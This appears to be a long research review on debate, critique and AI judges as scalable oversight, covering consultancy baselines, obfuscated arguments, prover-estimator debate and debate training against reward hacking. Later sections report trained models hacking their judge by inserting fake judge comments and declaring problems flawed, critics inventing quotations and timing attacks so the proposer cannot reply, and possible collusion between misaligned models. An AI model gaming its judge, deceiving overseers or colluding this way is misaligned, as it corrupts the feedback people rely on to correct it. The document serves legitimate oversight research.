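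A judge that accepts the consultant's answer 90% of the time is right in 90% of the cases where the consultant defends the right answer and in 10% of the others. Because the consultant is randomly assigned the right answer half the time, the judge's accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. If the consultant chose its own answer and was right 80% of the time, the same judge would score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, without being any better at spotting wrong answers. The random assignment therefore makes consultancy easy to beat.

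Hiding the story from the judges also favored debate, because the debaters could help just by finding the right passage. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), tested how much debate's advantage depended on this. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each and made about 5 million model calls. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and the same model and three weaker ones judged.

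Debate beat consultancy on every task when the experimenters assigned the answers to be argued. When the judge could not see an article that the debaters had read, debate also improved on the answer the judge gave without help, but showing the judge the article worked at least as well. In math, coding and logic, where there was no article to hide, debate gave weaker judges a small advantage or none over answering alone.

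Kenton and colleagues also tested letting the AI argue for the answer it chose. In this "open" consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong, so training on the judge's verdicts could reinforce the AI's mistakes. In open debate, an opponent argued for the other answer. Compared with open consultancy, the judge did slightly worse when the first debater was right but much better when it was wrong.

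The results may be modest partly because developers train models to answer questions but rarely to judge debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) supports the idea that AI judges are poor substitutes for people. The study recorded what judges believed before the debate, so that a judge who already knew the answer would not count as a success for debate. People corrected their judgments, but weaker models did not. Judges who started with little confidence gained the most.

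### When a critic helps a weaker model judge

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies tasks on which the judge can see everything. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution. Another instance of the same model, the critic, reads the solution and says whether it agrees and why. In the full debate, both then write rebuttals. Finally, a weaker judge from the same model family labels the solution correct or incorrect.

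The team compared this full debate with three shorter procedures:

- The judge sees the solution and the critic's first message, without rebuttals.
- The judge sees the solution and the proposer's speeches in its defense (open consultancy).
- The judge sees only the solution.

The tasks were 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, nearly 1,000 programming problems, and more than 700 competition math problems. The gap in ability between debater and judge was sometimes large. Working alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the logic puzzles, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

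The table gives macro-F1 scores, multiplied by 100. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for how well the judge identifies correct solutions and one for how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything gets a low macro-F1 because it never finds a wrong solution. If 60.8% of solutions are right, its accuracy is 60.8% but its macro-F1 is only 37.8.

| Task | Debaters and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
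|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B, 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B, 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Math | Qwen3.5 122B, 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Math | gpt-oss 120B, 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
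| Math | Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Full debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows, by 6 to 16 points. In plain accuracy, the gains in those rows were smaller, at 2.5 to 10.9 points. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. With the two Gemini models, for example, the judge approved a wrong solution in 18.3% of all cases under consultancy and 8.3% under full debate. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat the mistake.

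But consultancy is again a weak baseline. In math, every judge scored 7 to 11 points lower when it heard the proposer defend its solution than when it saw the solution alone. The gain for gpt-oss in math only made up for that loss. Full debate clearly beat the solution alone in four rows, was about level in three, and was 5 points behind in the last.

### A worked case

One of the programming problems asks for a program that takes two numbers, n and s, and builds a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. A tree has a root node with other nodes branching off below it, and a node's subtree is that node and everything below it.

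The proposer's program rejected a request as impossible only if s was less than n. The real minimum is higher. The sum is smallest when every other node hangs directly from the root. The root's subtree then has n nodes and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one, so the sum is

n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1.

For three nodes the minimum is 5, but the program accepted a request for 3.

Without a critic, the judge worked through the problem's three sample inputs and one easy case with two nodes, marked them all correct, and approved the program. When a critic was added, it objected that the lower bound was wrong and gave the formula. The judge derived the formula again, tried n = 3 and s = 3, and found that the program's tree had a sum of 5. It rejected the program, which passed only four of ten hidden tests. Elasky and colleagues note that the critic only had to make a specific claim that the judge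 could test, not solve the problem.

### Checking the critic or believing it

Every debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including the ones whose critiques didn't help. What separated the successes from the failures on code and logic was whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The error rates in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the same team's paper on those two tasks, give the following accuracies, on nearly identical sets of questions:

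| Debaters and task | Judge, solution only | Critic | Judge, after full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, logic | 75.8% | 90.9% | 91.7% |
| Claude, logic | 63.0% | 78.1% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3.5 122B, code | 78.3% | 89.4% | 87.9% |
| gpt-oss, code | 83.3% | 79.8% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.5 35B, code | 74.9% | 76.4% | 77.6% |

In the first three rows, the critic was 11 to 15 points more accurate than the judge, and debate raised the judge's accuracy to roughly the critic's. In the last two, the critic had little or no advantage over the judge. With only five pairings, this rule is plausible but not established.

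The judges also differed in how often they did their own checking. The team had Claude Opus read transcripts and note whether the judge had done so before reaching a correct verdict. In full debates, the judges in the first three rows checked for themselves 91 to 100% of the time. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. In the other debates, it mostly summarized what the debaters had written. No person checked these labels, but a few labeling mistakes wouldn't explain such a large drop.

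In one failure, a program gave the wrong output for n = 0, and the critic pointed to that case. The gpt-oss judge replied with a table that incorrectly showed the program handling n = 0 separately, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

It's unclear how much checking protected even the stronger judges. On code, the Qwen3.5 35B judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of that drop is because the questions critics get wrong are harder. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from the judge accepting a better critic's verdict without checking it, and a judge that does this is useful only while the critic is honest.

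The critic in the experiment had no reason to be dishonest. A commenter on the post objected that this made the procedure more like an elaborate grader than adversarial debate, which is what researchers most need to test for oversight. Elasky and colleagues accept the description and plan to train debaters in both cooperative and competitive versions.

The rebuttals had no measurable benefit. For the pairings in the first three rows, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94 to 99% of cases. For Qwen3.5 122B on code, the full debate used about 60,000 tokens per problem, compared with about 31,000 for the single critique.

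The size of the gain also depended on how badly the judge did without debate. On code, the Qwen3.5 35B judge was originally prompted to distrust the proposer's defense and look for counterexamples. A simpler prompt raised its score under consultancy and cut debate's lead over consultancy from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Keeping the original prompt but using Qwen3.5 122B as the judge cut the lead to 3.3 points. With both the simpler prompt and the larger judge, the lead was 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant.

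### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob can always tell which half of Alice's claim is wrong, but a real debater may not be able to. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described having people debate physics questions in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but neither could find the mistake in. They called these obfuscated arguments.

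Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Fast tests can show that such a number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime picks some number X and argues:

1. It has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But reliably choosing the false one at each step would amount to factoring the number, which is far too hard. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range again, and the debate will almost certainly end at a small claim that happens to be true.

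Barnes and Christiano give a general method for building a misleading argument. The dishonest debater picks a claim that would support the wrong answer, sounds like something an honest debater would use, and has about an even chance of being true. It repeats this many times. If ten such claims are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The argument almost certainly depends on at least one false claim, but even the debater who wrote it doesn't know which.

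The judge can't reject every argument in which someone suspects a hidden flaw, because a dishonest debater can raise the same suspicion about an honest argument. If an honest argument has 100 steps and the judge is 99% sure of each, the judge can be only 37% sure that all of them are right, assuming errors in the steps are independent. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may be reliable only for arguments short enough to check, or robust enough to survive a few errors.

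This problem remained after they had fixed several others. In free-form debates, dishonest debaters dodged questions and used words whose meaning they could change later. To stop these tactics, the rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made a statement, so the copy doesn't know how the debate continued. Free-form debate has stayed in use because it is simpler to run, and *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines its limits. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs.

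### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a way around the problem. Their protocol no longer requires the honest debater to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each of them is to be true. Alice then picks one and bets that Bob's probability is too low or too high. In simplified form, she receives

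a · (z − p),

where p is Bob's probability, a is +1 if she bets that it is too low and −1 if too high, and z is 1 if the claim turns out to be true and 0 if not. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The debate then moves on to the claim she picked. In the last round a human judgment decides z, while in earlier rounds Bob's estimates for the next set of smaller claims do, so he also loses if his estimates are inconsistent.

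Suppose Alice argues that a large number is prime by dividing the possible factors into four ranges and claiming that each range contains none. Both debaters know that exactly one of the claims is false, but not which. Bob gives each a probability of 75%, and gives no chance to all four being true together. If Alice picks one at random and bets that 75% is too low, her average gain is

¾ × 0.25 − ¼ × 0.75 = 0.

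Betting that it is too high also gains her nothing. She can profit only if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is, and an obfuscated argument works because she doesn't.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. If Alice is dishonest, an honest Bob can use computation comparable to hers to keep her from profiting on average. An honest Alice can win against any Bob if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the whole. Formally, if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

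If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has a ρ of 4, because a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. An argument that needs all of its 100 steps has a ρ of 100. If each step has a 1% chance of being the only one that fails, the conclusion is certain to fail. When no stable argument exists for a claim, the protocol rejects it even if it is true. This is safer than accepting a false claim, but it could exclude long mathematical proofs and other arguments in which every step matters.

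The theorem also has practical limitations. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of claims Alice makes at each step. This factor is 4,096 for four claims and more than a billion for ten. The reward guaranteed to an honest Alice is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ for a debate of depth d, which is 1/4,096 when ρ is 4 and the depth is 5. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the current version, from July 2026, corrects it.

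In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play this game. The prover and the estimator both started as Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and argued over questions about long stories. Larger models judged the final claims. The estimator's probabilities did not steadily improve, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's behavior barely changed, and its average reward was usually negative. Runs using models with 3 and 8 billion parameters had similar results.

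The prover hardly changed, so it can't have learned much, although Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses. In a sample debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the ones they were supposed to support, and the estimator kept giving probabilities near 50%. Guan and Hou do not think this refutes the theory, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. The experiment mainly shows that models this small can't yet play the game, so it leaves open whether capable ones would reach the behavior the theorem predicts.

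### What carries over to reviewing answers

The results of Elasky and colleagues apply most directly to ordinary review, because their critic is essentially a reviewer. Their evidence favors one independent critique over a long exchange, at least when the next step is to accept or reject an answer. This held even when the critic and the judge were the same model. With Qwen3.5 122B in both roles, a single critique raised the judge's macro-F1 on code by about 5 points compared with seeing only the solution. They controlled for extra computation with a second consultant, but a vote over several independent verdicts from the judge would be a tougher comparison.

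A developer can also use their test of whether a reviewer is useful. On a sample of questions with known answers, the reviewer should be better at spotting wrong answers than whatever acts on the review. If it isn't, more rounds are unlikely to help. The role prompt can also ask for objections that the next instance can test, such as an input on which a program fails.

In the math results, approval rose when the proposer argued for its solution, whether or not the solution was right. This is a reason not to show a reviewer the answerer's defense of its own work. A proof still needs its reasoning, but it can omit a paragraph on why it is convincing.

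The hidden-text experiments apply only where the reviewer lacks something the answerer has. The results of Kenton and colleagues are another reason to give the reviewer the missing text if it fits in the context window. The guarantees of prover-estimator debate don't apply to models that are only prompted to debate, because they concern debaters trained to play the game well, and asking for probabilities in a role prompt doesn't make them accurate.

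Obfuscated arguments are less of a threat in ordinary review, because the answering model hasn't been trained to fool its reviewer. But a long answer can still contain an accidental mistake that is just as hard to find as a deliberate one. Finding no flaw in a 100-step argument is therefore weaker evidence that it is correct than finding none in a five-step argument, and a harness that records both as PASS loses that difference.

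## Training models on their conversations

A harness has to run a new conversation for every question. Training could avoid this if a model learned to give, in one call, the answer it would otherwise reach only after a discussion. The outcome depends heavily on the training signal, meaning the text the model learns to imitate or the score it learns to raise. The signal can be correctness if there is an answer key or a program that runs tests. Otherwise, the models have to grade their own conversations, and mistakes they share can become part of the training signal.

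### Imitating the transcript

An early example is *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tried to make a model less harmful. The model answered a harmful request, criticized its answer using a written principle, and rewrote it. The team then trained a model on the rewritten answers so that it would give that kind of answer straight away. In large models, revisions written without a critique scored about as well for harmlessness.

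Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Debate, Train, Evolve*, used multi-agent debate as the teacher. Three instances debate a question for up to five rounds and take a vote if they still disagree. Each must say why its own answer might be wrong, name a flaw in its peers' reasoning, and add a new step if it changes its answer. These rules are meant to stop instances from copying a confident peer. A single model then answers the same question alone and receives the reward

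r = 2 · [same answer as the debate] + 0.5 · [correct format] + 0.5 · e^(−L/120),

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not, and L is the answer's length in tokens. A correctly formatted answer of 120 tokens earns about 2.68 if it matches the debate's answer and 0.68 if it doesn't. The reward uses no answer key, so the model also earns the full amount for repeating the group's mistakes.

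Training raised the average accuracy of six small models from 57.6% to 66.5% on GSM-Plus, a harder version of the grade-school problems in GSM8K. A debate among three untrained instances scored 64.1%, so one call to the trained model did better than the kind of debate it had learned from. But Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90.7% to 88.3%. A second cycle of debate and training added little and made the smallest models less accurate.

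Srivastava and colleagues compared the trained models with untrained ones and with debate, but not with a model trained to match a simple majority vote. Majority votes take less compute to produce than debates, and training on them might have worked just as well, since voting often performs as well as debate.

### Teaching a model to organize a team

Research tasks, such as testing a trading strategy on past prices and writing a report, have no single right answer to vote on. In October 2026, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, described a method for such tasks called MASS. One model, Qwen3.6 27B, does everything:

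1. It writes a workflow, a text that gives each instance's role and instructions, what each must report back, and the order in which they work.
2. It runs the workflow, compares the result with the best one so far, and uses its own feedback to write a new workflow.
3. After several attempts, it runs the best workflow 18 times, ranks the results by comparing them in pairs, and keeps up to 15 runs for training.
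4. The developers train the model to imitate those runs, after deleting the workflow from the prompt.

The last step means the model must learn to organize the work without instructions. After two cycles on eight tasks, its score per output token was 1.2 to 1.6 times as high on four research benchmarks. The scores themselves rose by varying amounts. On ScienceAgentBench, for example, the score rose from about 29% to 32%, but on DSBench it rose only from 0.473 to 0.482, which is within the noise. The model did not improve on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work.

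MASS kept the conversation and trained the model to start one on its own. In 110 runs without a workflow in the prompt, the original model successfully handed work to another instance only once. After two cycles, the trained model did so in 87.

Lee and colleagues also argue that training on team transcripts is more efficient than training on transcripts of one instance working alone. Outside judges preferred the work of a model trained on team transcripts to the original model's in 68.3% of comparisons. A model trained on solo transcripts reached 64.0%, although its training processed about 1.4 times as many tokens. However, the team runs were about 2.4 times as long as the solo runs, and judges preferred their results 85.1% of the time. The model trained on team transcripts was therefore imitating better work, which had also taken longer runs to produce.

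### Learning to use another answer

A model can also practice discussion itself. Choi and colleagues had shown that debate leaves expected accuracy unchanged if the instances only count one another's answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, extend that mathematical model by letting an instance also judge the arguments it reads. In each round, the instance adds m units of weight based on its own critique, as well as one unit for each of the n messages. If p is the right answer's share of the total weight S, and the critique gives that answer δ more than mp, its existing share of the m units, then

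expected new p = p + δ / (S + m + n).

The earlier example had a weight of 3 for the right answer, a weight of 2 for a wrong one, and five messages. Suppose the critique adds two units of weight. A critique with no insight would give 1.2 of those units to the right answer. If it gives 1.6 instead, δ is 0.4, and the chance of a right answer rises from 60% to 63.3%. The total weight grows every round, so the same insight raises that chance by less each time.

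To increase δ, Liu and colleagues sample eight answers to each math problem and keep only the problems on which the answers differ. They take one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, show them to the model in random order, and ask it to write a new answer. The model earns +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, both on its first attempts and after reading the pair. The table compares the results with those of ordinary training on correctness, averaged over four sets of competition problems.

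| Model | Training | One answer | Vote over five | Debate among five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Ordinary | 30.8 | 32.8 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | With debate | 32.3 | 34.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | Ordinary | 51.1 | 52.8 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | With debate | 52.4 | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | Ordinary | 52.7 | 54.2 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | With debate | 56.3 | 56.7 | 61.6 |

The training helped debates most, but it also improved the answers models gave alone. Some of the improvement may come from extra training data, because the added exercise gives the two larger models up to twice as many outputs per problem to learn from.

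The debate beat a vote of five but used more tokens. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's token formula, five instances that answer once and revise once use as many tokens as 10 + 20r samples, which is close to 30 when solutions are much longer than the problems. Liu and colleagues report votes over 32 samples on three of the four sets. On those three, the 8B model trained with debate scored 93.6%, 43.4% and 34.4% with a vote, and 88.0%, 37.9% and 32.2% with a debate. Voting therefore still looks like the better use of tokens, even for a model trained to debate.

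But training with debate also improved the 32-sample votes, by 7 to 10 points compared with ordinary training. A developer could use debates to train the model and then run it without them.

### Training the answerer and reviewer together

Kim and colleagues trained a critic for one particular answerer. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained one model as answerer, reviewer and reviser at the same time. The task is to build an interactive web page from a list of requirements. A program opens each page in a browser and tests it, which gives the answerer and the reviser a reliable reward.

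No program can run a critique, so the reviewer needs a different reward. Meng and colleagues combine two measures:

D = (share of failed requirements it reports) + (share of met requirements it accepts) − 1
H = (average reward of the revisions that follow its critique) − (reward of the draft)

Suppose a draft meets six of ten requirements. A reviewer that approves everything gets a D of 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. One that reports three of the four failures and wrongly objects to one of the six met requirements gets 0.75 + 0.83 − 1 = 0.58. For the first 15 training updates, the reward is D alone, because H also depends on whether the reviser can use good advice. After that, the reward is H + 0.2D. The reviewer is given the requirements and the page's code but not the test results, so the finished system can run without a browser.

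The table gives scores for Qwen3.5 9B on two benchmarks.

| What the training covered | WebRise, first draft | WebRise, revised | WebGen-Bench, first draft | WebGen-Bench, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.2 | 32.8 | 23.5 | 31.1 |
| Writing | 36.9 | – | 23.0 | – |
| Writing and revising, without critiques | 35.6 | 40.0 | 22.6 | 26.7 |
| Writing, reviewing and revising | 39.1 | 41.5 | 34.2 | 38.9 |

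On WebRise, the first draft alone gained 8.9 points, compared with 11.3 for the full loop, so a single call provided most of the benefit. That draft also scored higher than the first draft of a model trained only to write. Training with critiques raised the scores of revised pages by only 1.5 points on WebRise, but by 12.2 on WebGen-Bench.

The larger Qwen3.5 27B learned less from its conversations on WebGen-Bench. Training raised its first-draft score from 29.8 to 32.5, still below the 38.1 that the untrained model reached by reviewing and revising its work. When the trained model also reviewed and revised its drafts, it scored 42.8, so the conversation still helped after training.

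### When a model learns to fool its judge

Most requests have neither an answer key nor a test that a program can run. For these requests, developers can use another model as the judge and train on its verdicts, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The danger is that the trained model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better, which is called reward hacking.

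In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this and tested debate as a remedy. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style math problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. It could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, and the trained model soon solved more. Except in one comparison run, the team used the correct answers only to measure progress.

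With no critic, the proposer wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. The proposer's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to use authoritative language, to declare problems flawed, and to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such fake comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

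Two other remedies did not help. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, and making the proposer write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

### Adding a critic

In the debate version, the same model also plays a critic, which reads the solution and argues to the judge, and the model learns both roles at once. The judge votes eight times, and each role's reward is its share of the votes. If six votes favor the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so the critic gains only when the proposer loses.

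With the critic present, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training on the right answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the right answers, but the gain was only about two points. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and so don't know when to stop training.

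To keep the debate stable, Kenton and colleagues cut its learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the proposer's solutions. This difference between the procedures could itself delay reward hacking, which makes the result harder to interpret. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because the proposer in the debates didn't develop the impersonation habit even late in training, after its accuracy had leveled off.

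Once training ends, the developers keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the proposer's first answer becomes more accurate. Critiques meant for users to read would require a different kind of training.

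### The critic's own tricks

The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, but it also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. It wrote in bold and capitals and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. One version of its role prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it was rewarded only for winning.

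In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks, won on almost every problem, and caused accuracy to collapse. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. A critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error, but Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge's flaws unless some rule restrains them.

A separate experiment suggests that the judge was part of the problem. The team trained a critic to classify fixed solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well when the reward was based on the right answers. Progress was slow when the reward instead depended on getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have changed too rarely, or been too inconsistent, for the critic to learn from them.

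Replies from the proposer helped only when the judge was weaker. To weaken the judge, the team turned off its reasoning and limited its output to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the question, and the judge often accepted these claims. Letting the proposer respond restored accuracy almost to the level of debate with the normal judge. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference in early tests, which matches what Elasky and colleagues found without any training.

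### Whether the critic needs training too

Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that debates with a fixed critic, which would make training simpler, did no better than having no critic. They conclude that the two sides have to learn together.

Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent project that trained both the proposer and the critic, using an easier set of math problems and limiting the models to short reasoning. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. When the critic had two turns, it would first agree with the solution and then attack it in its last message, when the proposer could no longer reply. Accuracy can improve even if the judge rejects many correct solutions, as long as it rejects wrong ones at a higher rate.

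Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found no clear benefit from optimizing the critic in a 2026 study that trained no models. For each question, the group generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and a weaker model scored every pair. It then imitated training by choosing the highest-scoring of n randomly drawn solutions. If a solution ranks kth from the bottom among N, the chance of choosing it is

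(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being picked when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. Choosing the critiques that lower a solution's score most can optimize the critic in the same way.

The main tests used 28 questions on programming, formal proofs in Lean, and visual puzzles. On the programming questions, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding an ordinary critic prevented this. Optimizing the critic as well made no measurable difference in any of the three areas. Letting the proposer reply improved accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs, where giving the proposer more thinking tokens worked better than debate.

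Arcadia Alignment calls the result on critics inconclusive. The questions may have been too easy, and the data were too noisy to reveal small effects. The method also can't show what happens over a long training run, because it chooses among solutions the model already writes, whereas a model in training can discover new ways to get past a critic that never changes. This difference could explain why fixed critics were enough here but not in Google DeepMind's preliminary runs.

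### Tasks without a right answer

As of August 2026, Kenton and colleagues had tested debate training only on math. Arcadia Alignment's questions also had answers that a program could check. Neither study shows whether an opponent keeps the reward accurate for essays, advice or open-ended research, where RLAIF is most needed. MASS trained on research tasks, but without an opponent, and other models judged much of the work.

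Debate may be harder to use on tasks such as essay writing, because a judge can't check whether an essay's argument is shallow the way it can redo a disputed calculation.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with small models and measuring the results with a much stronger judge that takes no part in the training. This would detect tricks that fool only the weaker judge used in training, but not mistakes that both judges make. They also warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides are trying to win. Misaligned models could cooperate to deceive the judge, so Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose starting the training before models become misaligned.
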